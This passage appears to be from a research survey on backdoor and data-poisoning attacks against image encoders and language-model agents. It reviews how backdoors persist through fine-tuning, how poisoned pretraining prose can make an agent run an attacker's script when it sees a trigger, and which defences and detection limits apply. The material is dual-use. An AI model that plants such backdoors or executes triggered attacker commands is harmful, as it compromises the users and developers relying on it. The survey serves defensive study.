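BadEncoder's attacker controls the model, so these experiments don't directly show whether backdoors planted by data poisoning survive fine-tuning. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *CleanCLIP*. They trained CLIP-style models on CC3M's three million captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned (0.05%), and then fully fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, 50 per class. Three backdoors planted with false captions had an ASR of at least 99% before fine-tuning and 0% after it. The ASR of a fourth, planted with true captions, fell from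 83.6% to 0.2%.

Fine-tuning on only 5,000 labelled images also reduced the patch backdoor's ASR to 0%, but the model then classified only 12% of clean images correctly, compared with 41% after fine-tuning on all 50,000. The ASR after fine-tuning was at most 0.15% whether the attacker had planted 75, 300 or 1,500 poisoned pairs.

However, updating every parameter is not enough by itself to remove the backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs with CLIP's usual loss, the patch backdoor kept an ASR of 99.8%. The model had presumably already learned to match such pairs, so training on them required little change. Classifying a thousand kinds of object required larger changes to the encoder because it was a new task.

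The learning rate may explain part of the contrast, since it was ten times as high in the training with labels. When Sha and colleagues tested supervised backdoors at a very low learning rate, the ASR stayed high after 100 passes through clean data. At a rate a thousand times higher, the backdoor disappeared within one pass, though clean accuracy suffered.

In the same paper, BadEncoder's contrastive backdoor disappeared much faster under fine-tuning than the supervised backdoors did, but the attacks and tasks were too different to show that contrastive backdoors are generally weaker. For one supervised test, Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-100, trained a classifier, replaced its last layer and fully fine-tuned the model on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate of a BadNets trigger fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one pass and was still 22.1% after 100. Fine-tuning had even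 less effect when the task stayed the same. The success rate of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 fell only from 99.7% to 97.8% after 100 passes.

None of these studies tested whether full fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor from an encoder poisoned only through unlabelled images, as in SSL-Backdoor or CTRL. The CLIP results suggest that it would. But in SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, poisoned images lie among clean images of the target class in feature space, while in the CLIP models of Bansal and colleagues they formed a separate cluster. That difference could affect how easily fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

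### An attack designed to survive full fine-tuning

The newer attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) does survive fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who publishes an encoder and can guess what kind of task the victim will use it for. The attacker collects images for a similar task, fine-tunes several models on them to simulate the victim, and uses these models to search for a faint trigger that still works after fine-tuning. The attacker then trains the encoder on the task and the backdoor together, and afterward trains it to stop responding to the trigger. The victim's fine-tuning on clean data later restores the response.

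Jin and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones that also aim to activate during fine-tuning. In every case below, the victim updated the whole model on clean images that the attacker had never used.

| Task | Encoder | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | Best earlier targeted attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
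| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| Tissue samples, tumour or no tumour | ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Tissue samples, tumour or no tumour | CLIP | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The highest ASR, 97.8%, is the weakest evidence. The task has only two classes, and this ASR includes images that already belong to the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 50%. Two older attacks scored almost as high. The 87.1% for aerial photographs is much stronger evidence, because chance there is about 2% and no earlier attack exceeded 22.4%.

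The attack also worked when the victim used a different collection of aerial photographs. For this test, Jin and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of images from other classes whose prediction the trigger changed to the target class. This share was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2, a newer encoder trained without labels. In the house-number task, the ASR was 55% even though the victim's clean dataset had about 200 times as many images as the attacker's dataset.

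A larger difference between the two tasks did stop the attack. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the strict measure fell from 45.2% to 0.04%, even though both tasks had the digits 0 to 9 as classes. The attack also failed completely when the victim's data happened to include clean, correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker had used with the trigger.

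Two features of the design seem to explain its success. Encoders that had learned the task better before release kept more of the backdoor, although the correlation was moderate (0.54). The trigger also mattered. Jin and colleagues tried random noise, a regular wave pattern and an older attack's trigger. All three could work well in the encoder at first, but full fine-tuning largely erased the backdoors. This agrees with the results for BadEncoder, which used a plain white square.

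The attack is poor evidence about contrastive backdoors, because Jin and colleagues planted their backdoor with labels and cross-entropy. Even their CLIP encoder was no longer purely contrastive, since the published file's name indicates that somebody had already fine-tuned it on labelled ImageNet images. Their attacker also releases the model, as the attacker in BadEncoder does. Someone who only adds images to a dataset might be able to prepare a trigger on their own models, but can't choose the victim's loss or hide the backdoor after training.

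The claim about fine-tuning therefore needs to be narrower. Both supervised and contrastive backdoors in an encoder often carry over to a new classifier if the encoder stays frozen. In these experiments, full fine-tuning on a labelled task almost entirely removed the contrastive backdoors, including those planted through data alone. Only supervised backdoors survived such training, and only one of them kept most of its strength after a change of task. In that case, the attacker had designed and released the model so that the backdoor would survive the change.

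### Fine-tuning to remove a backdoor

Somebody who wants to use CLIP for zero-shot classification can't simply fine-tune it on labelled images, because the image encoder would no longer match the text encoder. CleanCLIP, the method that Bansal and colleagues developed, keeps the two together. It fine-tunes both on clean image-caption pairs with a weighted sum of two losses. One is CLIP's usual loss, and the other is a contrastive loss that matches each image to an augmented copy of itself and each caption to a reworded one. The backdoor links a trigger in the image to words in the caption. Training each encoder on its own kind of data should weaken that link, and the usual loss preserves the correct links. The results for the patch trigger show that the method needs both parts:

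| Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs | ASR | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Usual CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Separate losses for images and captions only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| CleanCLIP (both) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

The defence depends on having enough clean data. For the patch trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 53% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs, and 50% after 50,000. The patch was the hardest trigger to remove, although it is the easiest for a person to spot in the training data. For a blended pattern, 10,000 pairs were enough to reduce the ASR to 5.9%.

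Clean pairs from other datasets can also weaken the backdoor. With 100,000 pairs from two other captioned datasets, the ASR of the patch backdoor fell to 29% in one case and 2.5% in the other, and accuracy dropped by about four percentage points. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP model, which is far more accurate, by fine-tuning it on data that included 1,500 poisoned pairs. CleanCLIP then needed 250,000 clean pairs to reduce the ASR from 94.6% to 17%.

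The defender has to make sure that these pairs are clean. Bansal and colleagues took theirs from a copy of CC3M downloaded in January 2022, which they assumed was free of poison. A company that has to scrape its data from the web may have to make the same assumption. CleanCLIP also performed poorly against ToxicTextCLIP's poisoned captions.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed the attack in *BadCLIP* to withstand this kind of defence. They reasoned that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the clean data conflicts with it, so they optimised the trigger to make triggered images resemble real images of the target class in feature space. Clean photographs of bananas do little to weaken a backdoor that targets "banana", because the encoder already gives triggered images features similar to those of bananas. They also moved the trigger close to the text features of the target class,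 so that the model can learn the backdoor with only small changes to its parameters, which makes it harder to detect. Against fine-tuning defences, the attack's ASR was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks.

Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training and publishes the model, as in BadEncoder. They add that the attack would also work as data poisoning, because it uses CLIP's ordinary training method. That is plausible, but a data poisoner would have to prepare the trigger on one model and hope it works on another that the victim trains later.

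Defences that try to reconstruct the trigger have made some progress since. Jin and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on five CLIP models that carried their own backdoor. It flagged all five, and repairing the models with the reconstructed triggers reduced the ASR to 2.2% while accuracy stayed at 95%. CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP. Two other defences performed badly in the same paper. MARTINI, a general method that also reconstructs triggers, left an ASR of 81.5% in ResNet-50 models after further fine-tuning. DeDe, which checks single inputs, rejected 79% to 89% of clean inputs.

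For supervised backdoors, Sha and colleagues proposed super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high peak, making the model forget the trigger, and then lowers it to restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of the blended trigger from 99.7% to 8.2%, and clean accuracy was 93.7%. It worked with 10,000 images, a fifth of the clean training set, but with a tenth of the set the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Tripling the peak rate brought the ASR down in that case but lowered accuracy by about four points. Sha and colleagues did not try the method on encoders, where ordinary fine-tuning had been enough.

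### Whether a low success rate proves removal

All these studies judge a repair by adding the original trigger to test images and measuring the attack success rate (ASR). A low rate shows that this trigger no longer works in this model, but the backdoor may come back later.

Jin and colleagues found that, with several defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose again after further fine-tuning. One of these defences, MIMIC, trains a new version of the model to imitate a clean reference encoder. If the defender has no clean encoder, a pruned copy of the suspect one can serve as the reference. MIMIC reduced the ASR of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 models for aerial photographs from 87% to 0.3% with a clean reference and 2.9% with a pruned one. After further fine-tuning on clean images, the rates rose to 6.7% and 25.1% respectively. When the defender applied MIMIC with a pruned reference before the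 encoder's first fine-tuning, the ASR rose from 3.8% to 47.5% after fine-tuning.

Pruning alone had a similar effect. It lowered the ASR of the fine-tuned models from 87% to 20% but also cut their accuracy from 93% to 62%. Fine-tuning them again after pruning recovered the lost accuracy but raised the ASR to 48%. Low accuracy can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. Before the victim's fine-tuning, the released encoder had an ASR of 0.01% on this task, but it also classified only 2% of clean images correctly.

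This attack was designed to come back after it was removed, and an ordinary backdoor may not come back. But Sha and colleagues found a trace of an ordinary backdoor in a repaired model too. After fine-tuning had reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%, they poisoned the model again with the same trigger. The rate reached 93.5% after two passes through the poisoned data, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar rate.

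Measurements of the features are harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between the features of clean images and those of copies containing the blended trigger. Converted to cosine similarity, the results are 0.80 for a model that was never poisoned and 0.19 for the poisoned one. CleanCLIP raised the similarity to 0.72, and fine-tuning with labels raised it to 0.65. Both are still below the unpoisoned model's similarity, so some of the response to the trigger may have remained. But fine-tuning also changes features for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and the model fine-tuned with labels had an ASR of 0% despite its lower similarity.

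Testing only one version of a trigger can also miss a working backdoor. In a 2017 face-recognition experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the same poisoned model almost never responded to a faint version of the trigger pattern but nearly always responded to a strong one. A more convincing test of a repair would vary the trigger's strength and position, fine-tune the repaired model again on clean data, and repeat the measurements.

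## Poisoned pretraining text in language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict each word of a huge collection of text from the words before it. Pretraining resembles contrastive learning on unlabelled images in that nobody labels the data, but it doesn't use matching pairs. Each word acts as the label for the words before it, so someone who plants a document on the web writes all the labels in that document.

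### The next word as a label

For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the pretraining loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This is the loss of a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open models, has 151,669 of them. A continuation that the model finds improbable therefore changes it much more than ordinary text does, just as a false label or caption would.

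The attacker's continuation can't be mislabelled, though, because the correct next word is whatever the author wrote, even in a false sentence. The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poisoning therefore disappears. SafeCLIP can detect captions that don't fit their images, but defenders can't do the same for plain text, which has no separate label to check.

As with contrastive backdoors, an attacker who poisons pretraining text doesn't control what other people later build on the model. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs directly. With PPO, a form of reinforcement learning,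 the pairs are first used to train a separate model, whose scores then guide the training. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

| | Supervised backdoor | Contrastive backdoor from unlabelled images | Poisoned pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | A label | Another view of the same image | The next word |
| Attacker can write the target | With dirty labels | No | Yes |
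| Target can contradict the input | Yes | No | No |
| What others add later | Often nothing | A downstream classifier | Post-training |

The loss doesn't settle whether poisoned text also mixes with clean text in feature space, as contrastive poison mixes with clean images.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple behaviour, but whether an agent could learn a harmful action the same way remained open. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents whose output runs as commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

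Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add documents at random positions in the pretraining text and who knows nothing about the model or its later training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put each model through clean post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

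They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. That company's machines already contain such paths, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything once the agent is in use.

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. Their appendix also gives the share of individual answers that contained it. The table shows averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

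| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 answers | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Of the two measures, Hu and colleagues prefer the higher because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single encounter, the relevant figures are in the last column, where the strongest backdoor worked about half the time.

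Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than one might expect from the success rate for single answers. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, 4.0% of single answers contained the command. If every prompt had that chance, 32 attempts per prompt would produce the command at least once for $1 - 0.96^{32}$, or 73%, of prompts. The measured figure was 20%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some prompts and rarely or never on most of the others.

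Training runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company name, the figure for 32 answers ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the prompts differed too. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, excluding requests to download or install anything. They tested the company name on requests to set up a system, where running a remote script is a natural answer. A poisoned model might have given the attacker's command for such requests even if the path had named another company. Hu and colleagues report no test of this. They did check the rare-string tasks without the trigger, and at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. Models trained on clean text never produced it for any prompt.

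Post-training made the backdoor more visible. Right after pretraining, the figure for the largest model and the company name ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. It averaged 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the chat format in which they tested it. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

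### Rules in prose and example dialogues

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing the rule that links the trigger to the command into the pretraining text.

In the older method, each poisoned document is an example dialogue in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The attacker doesn't know which chat format the developer will use, so the documents use many public formats, none of which matches the developer's. In the new method, the documents state the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a piece of software works. They take many forms, such as changelogs and forum answers, and cover many technical subjects.

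Planted prose worked far better than planted dialogues. In the largest model, after all the post-training, the prose documents had a success rate of 92.7% with the company name, compared with 3.2% for the dialogues. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Prose is also harder to filter out because it lacks the formatting marks that make a planted dialogue conspicuous.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the dialogues teach a habit of responding, which clean example chats later overwrite, while the prose teaches a belief that the chats never correct. This is a conjecture, and a simpler explanation may be enough. The prose documents appeared in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20, so the model may have learned from the prose to connect trigger and command in a wider range of settings. The backdoor taught by the dialogues might also have worked in the chat formats they used. Hu and colleagues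 tested only the developer's format, so their results don't show whether post-training erased that backdoor or it never carried over to the new format.

### How much poison an agent backdoor needs

A poisoning rate of 0.1% here means about 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, with one training run per setting.

With 250 documents, the attack had a success rate of zero on all five models. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 0.07% of single answers, and at least once in 32 answers for 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that had been enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. The comparison is loose because that earlier experiment tested a much simpler behaviour and included no post-training,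 but it suggests that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

At a rate of 0.1%, the prose attack worked better on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their smaller tests don't show that success always rises with size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models also had more clean text, and each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

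### When clean preference training works

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean preference training almost completely suppressed a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned published models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. To poison an example, they added a short phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

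Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the ASR close to zero at every model size. On the smallest model, the ASR was 0% after clean DPO even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training only deactivates the backdoor. Their evidence comes from attacks on both stages, in which the attacker also swaps the better and worse answers in some preference pairs. On the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The effect was larger with PPO, where poisoning 5% of the preference pairs did almost nothing alone but kept an earlier backdoor working in the larger models.

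They call this the single-attacker illusion, because testing one stage at a time can make each attack look harmless. The combined results show that the earlier poison matters, but they are weaker evidence that a deactivated backdoor remains after clean training. The second dose of poison was present throughout preference training and may have kept the first backdoor from fading.

Another of their experiments tests this more directly. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with poisoned preferences. The backdoor did not come back. Clean DPO had left too little of it for this attack to revive, although some other attack might.

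### Why one backdoor survived and the other did not

Both studies took their preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about harmless answers, which makes the contrast between them more informative. The contrast may arise because training a model to refuse harmful requests works directly against the backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues, which makes the model comply with such requests. This training has little to do with the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which adds a download command to an ordinary technical task. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that training directly against the planted behaviour removed it much faster than general clean training did.

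Neither study tested this explanation, and they differ in several other ways that could matter:

- Hu and colleagues planted about 100 million tokens of poison. Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned examples in fine-tuning.
- Poison in pretraining takes effect while the model is still learning the language and facts that everything later builds on. This might make it harder to remove than something a finished model learns in a short fine-tuning run.
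- The DPO of Hu and colleagues was gentler. It had a fifth of the learning rate and only about 220 updates.
- Running a command and answering a harmful question are different kinds of behaviour, and one may be easier to unlearn than the other.

The single-answer figure for the company name also hardly changed in Hu and colleagues' largest model. It was 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the contrast.

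Separating these explanations would require planting the same behaviour at both stages and giving both models the same post-training. Until then, the two results support only the conclusion that clean training can remove a backdoor, but whether it does depends on what the training changes. The experiments on image encoders also fit this conclusion.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to a poisoned fine-tuning set can make the poison more effective instead of diluting it. They report poisoned datasets that had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor once they added clean examples of the same kind.

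Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show it. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt contained the first name, and none otherwise.

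Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps still produced no German. Nor does the effect depend on subliminal learning, since three other experiments showed it too:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour after the trigger | Poison only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
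| Outdated names of birds | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a patch, labelled 7 | Reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the total stayed at 970 examples, so the mixture with the higher rate contained a fifth as much poison. But the effect is small, because the model gave such answers 4.3% of the time before any fine-tuning.

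The digits are the easiest case to understand and are an ordinary supervised backdoor. In the poisoned data, every image of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 has the patch and the label 7, so either the patch or the digit's shape could predict the label. Clean, correctly labelled images of the same digits rule out the shape. The model therefore has to rely on the patch, and it labels other digits 7 as well when they have the patch.

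Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. It has one feature for the task and one for the trigger, and a penalty that keeps the weights small. The share of the trait that the trigger passes on is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

- $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task without the trigger).
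- $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task feature and the trigger feature. The trigger is only a small part of the prompt, so $c$ is much larger than $a$.

Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, and with $n_p = 5{,}000$ and $q = 1$, the share is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 clean examples, 63% with 5,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, the share stays at 3% however much the developer adds.

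The experiments mostly fit this pattern. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. In the cheating experiment, general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers, but only to 9.7%. The formula also implies that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and with 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor appeared once there were about 500 poisoned ones. The formula doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to create a backdoor in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, without any clean data.

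These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean text made little difference. But their poison worked without help from clean data, so adding more had less effect. Clean data may also not strengthen backdoors in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. In their experiments, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In the pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1% puts about four poisoned documents in each batch, but a rate of 0.0005% puts one document in every fifty batches.

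A developer therefore can't clear a suspicious fine-tuning dataset by training a model on it alone, because the same examples might become harmful when mixed with clean ones. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and mostly updated only a small set of added parameters. When they fine-tuned all of Gemma's parameters, the backdoor appeared but in most runs vanished later in training.

### Coding agents

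In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned post-training can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The post covers poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model).

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study of the second case. The team planted backdoors in two open models that write out their reasoning before they act. The trigger arrives in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file. The model then issues a harmful tool call in the standard format, so different coding programs will execute it. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

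The attacker first fine-tunes the model on recorded coding sessions, some of them poisoned. Adding matched clean copies of the poisoned sessions, without the trigger, can make the backdoor more precise. Clarke and colleagues studied a similar use of clean data. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting models outscored the originals on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them.

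This is a model-release attack. The attacker runs the reinforcement learning and can adjust its rewards to protect the backdoor, so the attack doesn't show that the backdoor would survive a victim's own training. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because in their experiments the developer ran the reinforcement learning on clean tasks and the backdoor still worked.

An attacker who supplies only data would also lack the repair stage, so the victim might notice that the model had become worse at coding. If the victim responded with more reinforcement learning, that might restore the model's ability without removing the backdoor, but Syros and colleagues did not test this. When the poisoned examples did not teach the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Someone who reads the agent's reasoning could therefore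 catch the attack, whereas its final reply to the user may mention only the task.

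## What a defender may assume about the attacker

Many of the defences described so far stop some poison and miss the rest, often because the attacker used a different trigger, true labels or fewer examples. A short argument explains why:

1. A detector needs some property that separates poison from clean data.
2. The attacker's choices affect whether the poison has that property.
3. The attacker's powers limit those choices.
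4. A detector is therefore justified only against attackers whose powers stay within a stated limit.

Someone might object that a good enough detector needs no assumptions, or that every working trigger must leave a trace whatever the attacker does.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, the model was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to other photographs. A cat in a hat is rare but plausible, and a detector that flagged it might also flag many other rare images that belong in the data.

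Some triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image has a similar effect for the deer class.

Statistical methods for finding bad data with mathematical guarantees rely on knowing what kind of distribution the good data follows, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

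Even a perfect description of clean data would not be enough to catch every attack. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed, but knows nothing about the attack. A coin toss decides whether the set contains poison, and the detector has to guess whether it does. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack.

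The number of possible images is finite but very large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. Suppose the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by up to 1%, and the detector must be wrong at most 10% of the time against every attack. By the formula of Pichler and colleagues, the training set would need at least about $10^{3698}$ images, while CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000.

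This is a worst-case result, and the worst case may not resemble real photographs. The obstacle also disappears if clean and poisoned data cannot overlap, for instance because the trigger never occurs naturally. But that is an assumption about the attacker, and it fails for the hats, which do occur naturally.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to what the attacker wants. They train many models on random parts of the dataset and measure how confidently these models give the dataset's label to examples with a certain feature. Let $g(k)$ be the average result when the training data contained exactly $k$ examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

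$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

One defense assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs equally often. It gives two reasons. First, a backdoor must raise $g$ from a low value without poison to a high value with all $p$ poisoned examples. The steps $s(0), s(1), \dots, s(p-1)$ add up to that rise, so at least one must be large. Second, if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

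The argument shows that the strength is large at some value of $k$, but the method measures it at only one value, where it may not be large. This mattered in one of eight tests on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the images poisoned, further poisoned images had no added effect on models trained on random halves of the data, presumably because the backdoor was already fully formed. The strength measure then ranked poisoned images above clean ones only 61% of the time, compared with 99% when the models were trained on random subsets of 30%.

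After that correction, the method worked against all eight attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of the images (20% in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85%, up from 11% to 76% without a defence, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three points. Each experiment required 100,000 small models.

Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which needs less compute, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this assumption because its labels are correct. The method's worst result, 71% accuracy on triggered images, was against a clean-label attack.

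### Whether a working trigger must leave a trace

Any trace a backdoor leaves helps a defender only if the defender can tell it apart from the similar trace left by a natural trigger, such as the tennis ball. The strongest-feature assumption is one version of the idea that a backdoor must leave a detectable trace because it has to change what the model does. In the setting of Pichler and colleagues, someone who knew the attack could do better than chance after seeing a single example, even where a detector that knows only the clean data has to guess.

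A dishonest trainer can hide the trace of a backdoor more thoroughly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one for some kinds of model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to backdoor a class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. The backdoor is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Honest models of this class also have such vectors, but nobody can find them efficiently, so the attacker's only advantage is knowing one.

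Both results require the attacker to control training. Someone who poisons data affects the parameters only indirectly. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted this way would be detectable, because existing defences find statistical traces of poison in a model's features. Qi and colleagues weakened those traces with poisoned data alone, but their attack became less effective as it became harder to detect. The objection therefore partly holds for data poisoners, but it doesn't identify which trace a defender should look for.

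### How powers limit choices

The attacker's powers limit these choices, but even a power that looks small can leave a lot of freedom. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could demand proof that the trainer had followed the algorithm exactly and still receive a model with a backdoor. By contrast, an attacker who spends thousands of dollars on expired domains can't change any captions.

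Evidence that an attacker is limited has to come from outside the suspect data, such as a contract that shows how many examples a contributor supplied. The defender also has to specify which attacker the limit applies to. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine-learning systems, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, because an employee and a customer can do different things.

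Defenders commonly make five assumptions: that nobody falsified the labels, that few examples are poisoned, that the defender has a trusted clean set, that the dataset has not changed since its maintainers collected it, and that whoever trained the model did so honestly. How many of these hold depends on who the attacker is.

### An owner of expired image domains

This attacker can't write false captions, but can make a true caption false by replacing the picture, as Carlini and colleagues did. The new picture contradicts its caption, and a defence like SafeCLIP can look for that mismatch. To avoid it, the attacker can find captions that already name the target and add the trigger to pictures that match them.

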